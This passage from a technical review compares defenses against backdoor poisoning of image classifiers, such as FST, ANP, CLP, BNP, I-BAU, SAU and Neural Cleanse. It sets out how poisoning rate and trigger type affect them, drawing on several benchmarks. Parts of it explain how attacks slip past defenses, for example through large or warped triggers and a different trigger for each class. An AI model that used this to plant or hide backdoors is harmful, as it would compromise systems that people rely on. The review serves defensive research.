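Tangled features seem to explain the change between poisoning rates better than the model's fit to clean images does. In Min and colleagues' LC results, the model's clean accuracy before any defense was 94.5% at a 5% poisoning rate and 94.3% at 1%. The model had not trained on the tuning images, so its accuracy on them should have been close to these figures. The fit was therefore about the same at both rates, yet LP removed the backdoor at 5% and left it intact at 1%. The whole-class problem doesn't arise here, because LC alters only half of the class at 5%. For BadNets, Blended and SSBA, clean accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.4 points lower at 10% than at 1%. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of fit, however, since two models with the same accuracy can differ in confidence.

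How closely the model already fits the clean tuning data helps explain why research groups get different results at the same poisoning rate. At 10%, plain fine-tuning removed the Blended and SSBA backdoors in Min and colleagues' tests but not in Zhu and colleagues'. Min and colleagues tuned on images the model had never seen, while Zhu and colleagues used images from the training set, which the model probably already fit almost perfectly.

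Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested how the choice of tuning images affects defenses. They trained models on 95% of the training set, at a 10% poisoning rate, and held out the other 5%. They compared defenses that used clean images from the 95% with defenses that used the held-out images, running each experiment five times. Against the Blended attack, plain fine-tuning struggled with the training images and did better with the held-out ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that images the model has not seen move its weights further from their backdoored starting values.

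Unseen images did not always work better than seen ones. They sometimes made ASR vary more for attacks that fine-tuning on seen images already handled well. Images from another source can also reduce clean accuracy. After plain fine-tuning against BadNets, clean accuracy was 88.7% with unseen CIFAR-10 images but 76.4% with similar images from ImageNet.

Fine-tuning on images the model hasn't seen isn't always enough, because Min and colleagues used such images at every poisoning rate and plain fine-tuning still failed at 1%. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could vary the poisoning rate of a dirty-label attack, keep the tuning images fixed, and record both the loss on those images and the distance between the features of triggered images and those of target-class images.

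### Feature shift tuning

Min and colleagues designed feature shift tuning (FST) to force the features apart without FE-tuning's loss of accuracy. A direct approach would increase the distance between the features of triggered and clean images, but the defender has no triggered images. FST uses the old last layer, w₀, as a substitute, on the assumption that its weights reflect the features the backdoored model had learned. It solves

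min over θ and w of L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖.

Here L is the classification loss on the clean images, ⟨w, w₀⟩ is the inner product of the new and old last-layer weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the constraint, training could lower the objective without limit by making w ever larger in the direction opposite to w₀. When w and w₀ both have length C, their inner product equals C² times the cosine of the angle between them, so the penalty depends only on that angle.

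The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Save the old last layer and replace it with random weights. Keep the feature extractor.
2. On each batch of clean images, update the feature extractor with the gradient of the classification loss.
3. Update the last layer with the same loss plus the penalty, whose gradient is αw₀. Each step thus subtracts a little of the old weights from the new ones.
4. Rescale the last layer to its original length, and repeat for ten epochs on CIFAR-10.

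FST's penalty pushes the last layer's weights away from their original direction. This changes the feature extractor indirectly, because the features have to work with the new last layer. FST keeps more clean accuracy than FE-tuning because its last layer can still learn.

On CIFAR-10, FST left an average ASR of 0.52% over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with rates from 0.3% to 5%. These included LC at 1% and 0.5%, where the usual ranking of the other methods did not hold. In separate tests with only 50 clean images, ASR stayed below 2%. The random last layer doesn't explain this result by itself, because ASR stayed well above FST's usual level when α was zero and fell below 5% as α rose to 0.1.

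FST did slightly worse as Min and colleagues made the features harder to separate. They tested it on Adaptive-Patch with 150 poisoned images and 150, 300 or 450 images that had the trigger but kept their correct labels. The ASR after FST rose from 0.3% to 2.2% and then 5.4%, although the attack itself became weaker. This fits the tangling explanation, but all three rates are low.

The choice of model matters more. FST at first failed to remove the backdoor from VGG19-BN, which ends in several linear layers. Min and colleagues then applied the penalty to all of those layers, and average ASR fell to 6.2%. The penalty made a large difference on CIFAR-10 but almost no difference on CIFAR-100 with a large pre-trained transformer, where average ASR was 0.34% for FST and 0.38% for FT-init, which lacks the penalty.

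### Why an independent benchmark ranked FST lower

Dunnett and colleagues found that FST did not surpass plain fine-tuning overall. It had a slightly lower ASR and kept slightly more clean accuracy, but it was worse at restoring the correct class on triggered images. That is a long way from Min and colleagues' results at 1%, where plain fine-tuning left BadNets untouched and FST removed it. Their setups differed in several ways:

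| | Min and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images on CIFAR-10 | 1,000 in the main tests | 2,500 in the main tests | 20, 100 or 1,000 |
| Had the model trained on them? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning rates | 0.15% to 30% | 5% and 10% | 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Main architectures | ResNet-18, Swin transformer | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large |

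The second row follows Wei and colleagues' classification of earlier studies.

The poisoning rates explain part of the difference. FST can help most where plain fine-tuning fails, which in Min and colleagues' tests was at rates of 5% and below. Dunnett and colleagues' rates included 10% and none below 1%. When plain fine-tuning works, FST has little room to improve on it. In Wei and colleagues' tests on BadNets at 10%, with unseen images, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 1.9% and FST left 0.2%, but FST's clean accuracy was about two points lower.

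The clean data used probably affects the ranking too. Only a third of Dunnett and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 had as many clean images as Min and colleagues' main tests. Dunnett and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods generally lost more clean accuracy when images were scarce, and they suspect overfitting. Pruning methods were less affected, so a ranking made with 1,000 images may favor fine-tuning more than one made with 20. FST's good results with 50 images suggest that quantity isn't the only factor, although those images were also unseen.

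Settings and architectures are other possible causes. On GTSRB, Dunnett and colleagues set the penalty weight α to 0.01, a tenth of the value Min and colleagues used. They also note that the penalty doesn't adjust to the size of the last layer, which differs between architectures. If their version of FST applied the penalty only to the last layer, it may have failed on VGG for the reason Min and colleagues found. Dunnett and colleagues' published comparisons don't isolate these causes.

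The two groups agree more closely on FT-SAM, the exception to Dunnett and colleagues' finding that the poisoning rate matters little. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version, FT+SAM, with a larger neighborhood than Zhu and colleagues had used, because the original setting did not remove enough of the backdoor. Against BadNets, FT+SAM left an ASR of 3% at a 5% poisoning rate, 24% at 1% and 43% at 0.5%. Against SSBA, it left an ASR below 3% at all three rates, so how much the defense weakens at lower poisoning rates depends on the attack.

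FST's effectiveness also depends on the attack. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), FST with 2% clean data reduced the ASR of every earlier attack tested to single digits across several datasets and poisoning rates, but the paper's new attack kept an ASR between 31% and 100%.

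## Defenses that prune neurons or unlearn a reconstructed trigger

Pruning and unlearning methods first search for a trait that distinguishes the backdoor from the rest of the network, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights without identifying which ones carry the backdoor. The poisoning rate can make this trait easier or harder to find.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) introduced ANP, which relies on backdoors being easy to activate without the trigger by changing the network's weights. When the weights are changed slightly in the most harmful direction, a backdoored model misclassifies more clean images than a clean model does, many of them as the attacker's target class.

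The defender needs the model and some clean images:

1. Give every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. In an image classifier, a neuron here means one channel of a convolutional layer.
2. Find the change to the neurons' weights and biases that raises the loss on clean images most, within a limit of ε in either direction.
3. Adjust the masks to lower both the ordinary loss and the loss under this change.
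4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then remove all neurons whose mask is below a threshold.

With m for the masks, w for the weights, b for the biases and L for the loss on clean images, ANP solves

min over m of λL(m·w, b) + (1 − λ) max over ξ and ξ′ of L((m + ξ)·w, (1 + ξ′)·b),

where all entries of ξ and ξ′ lie between −ε and ε. Min and colleagues set ε to 0.4 and λ to 0.2, so the loss under disturbance counted four times as much as the ordinary loss. A neuron that clean images hardly need, but that does a lot of damage when disturbed, ends up with a low mask.

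Wu and colleagues expect a higher poisoning rate to make the backdoor more pronounced and its neurons easier to identify. Against SIG, ANP pruned 328 neurons at a 5% rate and 466 at 10%. After pruning, the triggered images still clustered together at 5% but had separated at 10%. This is weak evidence that the rate has an effect, because SIG poisons the whole target class at 10% and the number of pruned neurons also depends on the pruning threshold.

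ANP needs enough clean images to estimate the masks. Dunnett and colleagues describe earlier tests on CIFAR-10 in which ANP stopped working with fewer than 100 clean images. In their own tests, the median attack success rate (ASR) after ANP was higher with fewer clean images.

### CLP: pruning without data

Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) removes channels whose output changes too much when their input changes slightly. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The defender estimates this constant for each channel as the largest singular value of the channel's weights, arranged as a matrix. A faint trigger has to change the network's output a lot, so the channels that respond to it should have high constants. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) reports a strong correlation between a channel's constant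 and how much the trigger changes its activation.

In each layer, the defender removes the channels whose constant exceeds

τ = mean + λ × standard deviation,

with both statistics taken over that layer's channels. Dunnett and colleagues object that most channels respond to the trigger at least a little and don't form two distinct groups, so there is no natural place for the cutoff.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, ASR after CLP mostly rose with the poisoning rate. They suggest that more poison involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to remove most of them without hurting clean accuracy. The formula for τ points to another problem. Suppose a share q of a layer's channels carry the backdoor, and their constants all exceed those of the other channels by the same amount. These channels raise the mean and standard deviation, and with them the threshold. However large the difference,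 they can exceed the threshold only if

q < 1/(1 + λ²).

If λ is 3, CLP removes none of the backdoor channels once they make up more than 10% of the layer. This explains the trend only if higher poisoning rates spread the backdoor that widely, which Wu and colleagues consider likely but don't demonstrate. Stronger attacks also account for part of the increase.

### BNP and EP: pruning by activation statistics

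BNP and EP use the values a neuron computes before its nonlinear step. The distribution of these values usually has one peak for an ordinary neuron, but tends to have two for a backdoor neuron, one for clean images and one for poisoned images.

BNP detects the second hump indirectly, using the batch normalization layers that many networks contain. These layers record each channel's mean and standard deviation during training, so a backdoored model's records include the poisoned images. BNP measures the same statistics on clean images and computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the bell curves defined by the two sets of statistics. The divergence is zero if the curves are identical and grows as they move apart. BNP then prunes the channels with unusually large divergences.

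The rate should have a large effect on this measure. Suppose a neuron's values have mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images, and lie Δ higher on average, with the same spread, on poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate p, the layer records

mean = μ + pΔ and variance = σ² + p(1 − p)Δ².

For a neuron that responds very strongly to the trigger, with Δ = 10σ, this gives:

| Poisoning rate | Shift in the recorded mean | Recorded standard deviation | KL divergence |
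|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01σ | 1.05σ | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.05σ | 1.22σ | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.1σ | 1.41σ | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.5σ | 2.40σ | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1σ | 3.16σ | 3.8 |

The divergence is about 1,600 times as large at 10% as at 0.1%. At 0.1%, ordinary differences between the training images and the defender's clean sample could easily hide it. BNP should therefore do much better at high rates, unless so many channels have unusually high divergence that they raise the threshold, which BNP sets the same way CLP does.

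Wu and colleagues found that BNP and EP each gave very different results against different attacks, with no such simple trend. They suspect that the activation patterns vary with both the trigger and the poisoning rate, which in the table's terms means that Δ isn't constant. Dunnett and colleagues found that BNP worked well against BPP but did worse against Blended than any of the other leading methods they compared.

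EP looks for a similar pattern in the model's responses to the poisoned training data, so someone who has only downloaded a checkpoint can't use it. ANP, BNP and EP depend on batch normalization layers, at least in their standard code, so Min and colleagues couldn't run ANP on a Swin transformer.

### I-BAU: finding and unlearning a universal change

I-BAU searches for the backdoor's shortcut, a single change that leads to the same wrong answer on almost any image, and trains the model to resist it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine the two tasks into one problem:

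min over θ, max over δ, of L(x + δ, y; θ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the model's weights, x is the clean images and y is their correct labels. The inner step finds the change δ that does the most damage when added to every image. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the images correctly with that change added. Neural Cleanse instead finishes its search before it repairs the model, and it looks for a pattern that covers few pixels.

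Simply alternating between the two steps is unstable because the search rarely finds the worst δ. I-BAU therefore updates the weights with the gradient

∇θL + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ∇δL.

The first term treats δ as fixed, and the second accounts for how δ would change with the new weights. If the search had found an exact maximum inside the limit, ∇δL would be zero and so would the second term. The search usually stops before reaching such a maximum, so the second term corrects the update.

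A higher poisoning rate should strengthen the shortcut and make it easier to find. Wu and colleagues also found that altered triggers, such as a patch in another corner or a fainter overlay, generally activated the backdoor more reliably in models trained at higher rates. That could help I-BAU, since its search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, but it could also hurt if unlearning one version leaves others intact.

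Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on eleven attacks and two datasets and report that it was more robust to changes in the poisoning rate than its competitors.

### SAU: keeping only shared adversarial examples

Even clean networks have adversarial examples, so a search like I-BAU's may find a weakness unrelated to the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues describe tests for a related method, PBE, in which backdoored models assigned at most 61% of the adversarial examples to the target class.

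*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) tries to filter out unrelated weaknesses. SAU keeps a frozen copy of the original backdoored model and looks for changes that fool both this copy and the model under repair in the same way. For each clean image x with correct label y, it solves

max over δ of (λ₁/2)[L(x + δ, y; θ) + L(x + δ, y; θ₀)] − λ₂ JS(f(x + δ; θ), f(x + δ; θ₀)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

θ₀ is the frozen copy's weights, and JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions differ. The first part rewards changes that fool both models, and the second penalizes disagreement between them.

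SAU differs from I-BAU in two other ways. It finds a separate δ for each image, which suits triggers that vary from image to image. When δ fools the model, training lowers the probability of the wrong class the model predicted, while a separate loss preserves accuracy on clean images. The model can therefore stop choosing the target class without learning the correct one. In one test in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, on a model with a clean accuracy of 45%, SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets from nearly 100% to zero, but the model classified only 6.3% of the triggered images correctly. I-BAU left the ASR at 99.9% in the same test.

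Like I-BAU, SAU should benefit from a higher poisoning rate if that makes changes resembling the trigger easier to find. Dunnett and colleagues saw little sign of this, but they tested no rate below 1%, and ANP also looked reliable at 1% in Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, SAU was the most consistent method across architectures and did worst against SSBA and WaNet.

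Xu and colleagues provide repeated runs of BadNets, WaNet and BPP at a 10% poisoning rate, with two training schedules for each attack. SAU reduced ASR to 5% or less in 37 of 39 models, plain fine-tuning in 36 and I-BAU in 31. Since fine-tuning did almost as well as SAU here, SAU's advantage must come from harder attacks.

### Large jumps between rates

Like I-BAU, ANP performed relatively well at all five poisoning rates that Wu and colleagues tested, except against a few attacks. Min and colleagues' results show how large the exceptions can be. The table gives the ASR, in percent, after each defense.

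| Attack and dataset | ANP, 5% | ANP, 1% | ANP, 0.5% | I-BAU, 5% | I-BAU, 1% | I-BAU, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 43.5 | 24.6 | 15.7 |
| SSBA, CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 85.0 | 18.3 | 37.8 |
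| LC, CIFAR-10 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 98.2 | 42.3 | 10.3 | 81.9 |
| Blended, GTSRB | 0.0 | 41.0 | 45.1 | 8.4 | 73.4 | 63.1 |

ANP is steady on CIFAR-10 except against LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Its ASR averages 2.9% over the other 18 tests on that dataset, including one with Adaptive-Blend. I-BAU is much less steady. Against SIG, it leaves an ASR of 85% at a 5% poisoning rate but 18% at 1%, although more poison should make the shortcut easier to find. The trigger may be too large for I-BAU's limit on δ, but that can't explain the difference by itself, because the trigger is the same at both rates.

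The direction of the trend can also depend on the dataset. As the poisoning rate falls, I-BAU gets better against Blended on CIFAR-10 and much worse on GTSRB. Without a defense, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 92.5%, so a weaker attack can't account for I-BAU's improvement there.

The ranking of ANP and I-BAU against SIG reverses between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. ANP leaves a lower ASR than I-BAU in 15 of the 18 CIFAR-10 results in the table, including SIG at every rate. On GTSRB, Min and colleagues tested SIG at poisoning rates of 0.4%, 0.25% and 0.15%. ANP left an ASR between 29% and 58%, while I-BAU left no more than 5.4%. Both the dataset and the poisoning rates changed, so either could explain the reversal.

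Min and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 54.46% for I-BAU on CIFAR-10, but their individual results average 21.3%. The corrected figure moves I-BAU from last to fifth of the seven defenses.

### How the choice of threshold affects the ranking

Pruning methods are sensitive to how much the defender prunes. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defense on CIFAR-10, using the BadNets and Blended attacks at a 5% poisoning rate. The setting had a very strong effect on both ASR and clean accuracy for ANP, CLP and EP, but only a minor effect for I-BAU.

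I-BAU's jumps are therefore unlikely to come from its settings, which Min and colleagues kept the same at all rates. However, Wu and colleagues' test didn't include SIG or LC. Differences between training runs are another possible cause, since Xu and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of models repaired with I-BAU varied considerably between runs.

ANP's threshold is a more serious problem for rankings. Xu and colleagues report that the *BackdoorBench* code tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set, as long as clean accuracy falls by less than a tenth of its original value. A real defender can't do this without images that contain the trigger. Min and colleagues similarly chose among thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. This gave ANP an advantage over the other defenses in their comparison, which had fixed settings for each dataset.

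To see how much this kind of selection matters, Xu and colleagues reanalyzed saved ANP runs, most of them at a 10% rate, using a rule that ignores ASR and prunes as much as possible within the same accuracy limit. On backdoored models, this rule gave the same threshold as the benchmark in 97 of 110 runs, and ANP removed the backdoor equally often under both rules for all nine attacks. A defender willing to give up that much accuracy can therefore do about as well as the benchmark at a 10% rate, though ignoring ASR lowers accuracy more on models that have no backdoor. These runs provide little evidence about rates below 1%, where Min and colleagues saw ANP fail.

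The accuracy limit may matter more than access to the ASR. In a separate experiment with BadNets at a 5% rate, Xu and colleagues let ANP lose at most two percentage points of clean accuracy. ANP pruned too little and removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models, leaving an average ASR of 51%. The stricter limit probably isn't the only reason, because plain fine-tuning also did much worse with this experiment's different training code.

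Min and colleagues accepted a loss of 0.3 points of clean accuracy when ANP was used against SIG at a 5% poisoning rate, but 10 points against BadNets at 0.5%. If they had limited the loss to five points, they would have had to report a more lightly pruned BadNets model, probably with a higher ASR. Even with the heavier pruning, ANP's ASR in that condition was slightly higher than that of I-BAU, which lost less than four points of clean accuracy.

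The same selection makes a badly chosen threshold a less likely explanation for ANP's failure against LC at 0.5%. Min and colleagues could see the ASR at every threshold they tried. That model lost only 2.4 points of clean accuracy, and they had accepted a much larger loss against BadNets at the same rate, so there was room to prune more. If they applied the same standard to both attacks, no threshold in their range removed the LC backdoor with a similar loss of clean accuracy. On GTSRB, against SIG at 0.15%, the result they reported for ANP has exactly the same ASR and clean accuracy as the undefended model.

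Lower poisoning rates may also require heavier pruning. Xu and colleagues trained three models with BadNets at a 1% rate and three at 10%, then ran four defenses on each. Average ASR was similar at the two rates (94% and 97%), but the defenses removed the backdoor less often at 1%. Only fine-pruning with 40% of the channels removed worked on all three models poisoned at 1%. With so few models, this result is only suggestive, but a defender who copies a pruning level from tests at 5% or 10% may prune too little against an attacker who uses less poison.

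## How the type of trigger changes which defense wins

Changing the trigger can change how defenses rank even when the poisoning rate stays the same. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after each of six defenses that Min and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Defense | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | SIG | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
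| I-BAU | 1.8 | 43.5 | 6.8 | 85.0 | 42.3 |
| NGF | 2.6 | 21.2 | 2.6 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| FT+SAM | 3.0 | 40.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| FE-tuning | 3.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 21.7 | 35.7 |
| FT-init | 20.0 | 60.9 | 43.7 | 55.8 | 60.0 |

Five of the six defenses are so close together on BadNets that their order means little. The gaps between them are larger on the other attacks. I-BAU is second against BadNets and last against SIG. FE-tuning beats FT+SAM by 30 points against Blended but loses to it by 20 against SIG. Each figure comes from a single run.

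Every defense relies on some trait of the backdoor, and whether the backdoor has that trait depends on the trigger. The next table sorts nine attacks by properties that Dunnett et al. and Wu et al. use to classify them. One of the attacks, LF, adds a smooth pattern that the attacker finds by optimization.

| Attack | Area changed | Same trigger in every image? | How it changes the image | Labels |
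|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | Yes | Overwrites pixels | Changed |
| LC | Small patch | Yes | Adds a patch | Correct |
| Input-Aware | Mostly small areas | No | Overwrites pixels | Changed |
| Blended | Whole image | Yes | Mixes in a picture | Changed |
| LF | Whole image | Yes | Adds a smooth pattern | Changed |
| SIG | Whole image | Yes | Adds faint stripes | Correct |
| SSBA | Whole image | No | Adds a faint pattern | Changed |
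| BPP | Whole image | Same rule, different pixel changes | Reduces the colors | Changed |
| WaNet | Whole image | Same rule, different pixel changes | Bends the image | Changed |

These categories aren't enough to predict how defenses rank. Blended and SIG both add a fixed, faint pattern to the whole image, but the ranking of FE-tuning and FT+SAM reverses from one attack to the other.

### Small patches and whole-image overlays

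Neural Cleanse (NC) depends heavily on the size of the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), reasoned that making a clean model classify every image as "bird" takes a large change to the images, whereas in a backdoored model the trigger is enough. The smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger, so the target class should stand out. The defender proceeds as follows:

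1. Pick a class t. Look for a pattern Δ and a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, that turn clean images x into members of that class:

   x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

2. Keep the mask small by solving

   min over m and Δ of L(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁,

   where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. Adjust λ so that the model assigns more than 99% of the altered images to t.
3. Repeat the search for every class.
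4. Compare the mask sizes. Flag a class if its mask is more than two deviations smaller than the median, where one deviation is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median.
5. Use the recovered pattern to block suspicious inputs, prune neurons or retrain the model.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on four BadNets models whose trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, with 10% to 20% of the training data poisoned. They also tested two face-recognition models with triggers covering 7%. The method flagged all six and none of their clean counterparts. On traffic signs, the original trigger had a mask size of 16, and the recovered one had a mask size of 14.7 and was in the same corner. On one of the face models, the original trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different place that set off the same backdoor.

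A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. A 3×3 patch has a mask size of 9, while blending in a picture at 20% strength takes a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel, or 205 in total. Suppose the clean classes have a median mask size of 100 and a deviation of 20. The patch is then (100 − 9)/20 = 4.6 deviations below the median, so the defender flags its class. The overlay is larger than the patterns that already work on clean classes, so the search will probably find a pattern of ordinary size for its target class too. That class won't stand out unless the model also reacts to some small part of the overlay.

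*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the method as a search for the smallest adversarial patch, which works only if triggers are smaller than the patches that fool clean models. A trigger can be hard to see and still be too large for this test. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of triggers that look like natural reflections, which barely change how an image looks but have a large mask, so the defender can reconstruct one correctly and still not flag it. An attacker can also plant a different trigger for every class, as in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), so that no class stands out as unusual.

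Neural Cleanse's search can fail even on the patches it was designed for, because it sometimes returns a pattern that is not the smallest. This may be why Neural Cleanse removed BadNets in only eight of the eleven repeated runs by Xu and colleagues. If the defender flags no class, nothing is repaired and the backdoor stays as strong as it was.

Six of the eight attacks that Dunnett and colleagues tested change the whole image, which may be why Neural Cleanse was notably worse than fine-pruning at lowering ASR in their study. They ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10, because the computation it needs grows with the number of classes. Wang and colleagues took 5.2 hours to search all 1,283 classes of one face-recognition model.

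### Matching the norm to the trigger

I-BAU and SAU limit the L2 norm of the change they search for, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value. A patch and an overlay can have similar L2 norms. Suppose a patch changes each of its 27 color values by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an overlay changes each of the image's 3,072 values by 0.06. Their L2 norms are 0.5 × √27 = 2.6 and 0.06 × √3,072 = 3.3. The same two triggers would differ about 23-fold in Neural Cleanse's mask size.

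Dunnett and colleagues found no reliable advantage from using a mask-size penalty against patches or an L2 limit against smooth overlays. Penalizing mask size did not noticeably help against small triggers, and methods with an L2 limit still had trouble with Blended and SSBA. The evidence is stronger for the L2 methods because Dunnett and colleagues tested five of them and only one method, Neural Cleanse, that penalizes mask size.

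With a suitable norm, the search can find the real trigger, but it can also find ordinary adversarial perturbations, which fool clean models too. Dunnett and colleagues attribute SAU's good results to the way it filters these out.

### Fixed triggers and triggers that vary

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU look for one change that works on every image. This suits BadNets and Blended but not Input-Aware, whose trigger for one image doesn't work on another. SAU avoids this problem by searching for a separate change for each image. Triggers that vary between images should therefore be harder for most defenses.

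Dunnett and colleagues, by contrast, found that most defenses left a lower median ASR against varying triggers than against fixed ones. They note that several recent methods, including SAU, were designed with varying triggers in mind.

The comparison also confounds trigger type with who trains the model. All four fixed-trigger attacks only poison the data, while in three of the four varying-trigger attacks (Input-Aware, BPP and WaNet) the attacker runs the training. SSBA is the only varying-trigger attack in the study that leaves training to the victim, and it was one of the two hardest attacks, along with Blended. The other three may be easier to remove mainly because of how the attacker trains the model, rather than because their triggers vary.

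Wu and colleagues provide a possible mechanism. Using CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, they measured how sharply the loss on triggered images rises as the weights move away from those of the backdoored model. The loss was flat for LF and SIG, but could be very steep for Input-Aware, SSBA and WaNet. It was also steep for BadNets, an exception among the fixed triggers. When the loss is steep, a small shift in the weights should disrupt the backdoor more easily. This would explain why defenses remove Input-Aware and WaNet more easily, but not why SSBA is hard to remove.

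### Added patterns and warped images

WaNet warps the image, so each pixel's new value depends on the pixels around it. No single mask and pattern can reproduce this for all images, and *WaNet* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse fails to detect the attack.

That result depends on the attacker also training on images with random warps and correct labels, as is normally done, so that the model learns to react only to one particular warp. When the WaNet researchers left these images out, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. The pattern it recovered was a few scattered points, which suggests that the model had learned small pixel artifacts of the warping and not the warp itself.

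A defense can also succeed against a trigger that it doesn't model correctly. I-BAU models triggers only as added pixel changes, but it cut WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 1.2% in Min and colleagues' tests at a 5% poisoning rate. Perhaps the backdoored model had also learned artifacts, or perhaps the retraining disturbed the backdoor without finding the trigger.

Some triggers are even further from a fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point to changes of image style, which earlier reconstruction methods miss. *BEAGLE* (2023) argues more generally that scanning models by reconstructing triggers becomes ineffective when the defender doesn't know the form of the attack.

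### Changed labels and correct labels

Clean-label attacks undermine checks for wrong labels, such as the retraining test in activation clustering. With SIG, the images in a poisoned "bird" cluster show birds, so the retrained network will probably classify them as birds and the defender will keep the poisoned images.

Abad and colleagues found that the clean-label attack Narcissus was much harder to remove than simple triggers on CIFAR-100. PDB and NAD reduced ASR to 1% or less on simple triggers and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus had an ASR of about 69% without a defense. AIBD and Metasift lowered it the most, but only by ruining clean accuracy.

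Trap and Replace offered a more usable compromise. It draws the backdoor into a part of the network that the defender then replaces. Against Narcissus, it left an ASR of about 22% and lowered clean accuracy from about 80% to about 53%. Its results also depend on the architecture: averaged over attacks, it left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 but 51% on a vision transformer.

PDB and NAD also struggled with at least one attack besides Narcissus. At a 5% poisoning rate, where Abad and colleagues could not run Narcissus, the average ASR over the other four attacks was still 22.0% after PDB and 20.5% after NAD. If three of those attacks had an ASR near 1%, the fourth must have been around 80%. The fourth was probably AdvDoor, since BadNets, Blended and WaNet have simpler triggers. This is an inference from the averages and assumes that they weight all four attacks equally.

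### Where the benchmarks agree on hard attacks

Blended is hard to defend against in two of the three benchmarks. Dunnett and colleagues found that Blended and SSBA had the highest median ASR after most defenses. In Wu and colleagues' overview at a 5% rate, most defenses had a low DER against Blended on all four datasets. Abad and colleagues counted it among the easier attacks to defend against on CIFAR-100, but on the three convolutional networks they trained on that dataset, Blended succeeded about half the time or less before any defense, so the defenses had less to remove.

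Dunnett and colleagues found that BNP did well against BPP but was the worst of the eight leading methods against Blended. They don't explain why, but BPP may shift the activity of individual channels, which BNP measures, more than Blended's faint overlay does.

FT-SAM and SAU were the most consistent methods across attacks, but both were weaker against SSBA. FT-SAM was also weaker against Blended, so a test with many overlays may favor SAU. SAU was also weaker against WaNet, so a test with many warped images may favor FT-SAM.

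### Is BadNets an easy test?

Wu and colleagues concluded that most defenses easily remove BadNets, but Dunnett and colleagues were surprised to find that most methods, except FT-SAM and SAU, had widely varying results against it. Wu and colleagues' overview covers a single architecture and poisoning rate, with plenty of clean data, while Dunnett and colleagues pooled results from several architectures and poisoning rates and sometimes gave the defender only two clean images per class.

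BadNets can also be harder to defend against than attacks with less obvious triggers. Min and colleagues tested BadNets and SSBA on Tiny ImageNet with a Swin transformer. The table gives the ASR, in percent, at a 1% poisoning rate.

| Defense | BadNets | SSBA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 89.1 |
| I-BAU | 95.5 | 68.5 |
| FT+SAM | 98.4 | 21.5 |
| NGF | 34.6 | 13.2 |

All three defenses also left a higher attack success rate for BadNets at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.5%. FT+SAM failed against the visible patch but largely removed the backdoor triggered by the nearly invisible pattern.

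Abad and colleagues found that incompatibility clustering barely weakened BadNets on CIFAR-100, leaving an ASR of 93.8% compared with an average of about 98% without a defense. They argue from this result that a defense built for difficult attacks doesn't necessarily handle simple ones.

BadNets is easy to defend against in the conditions that researchers use most, such as CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate with plenty of clean images. Stopping it there is only weak evidence that a defense is good, though failing to stop it is a serious warning. BadNets is also useful for testing the effect of the poisoning rate. Without a defense, it works almost perfectly at every rate that Min and colleagues tried, so the strength of the original attack doesn't explain any change in ASR across those rates after a defense.

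### Why rate and attack type are hard to separate

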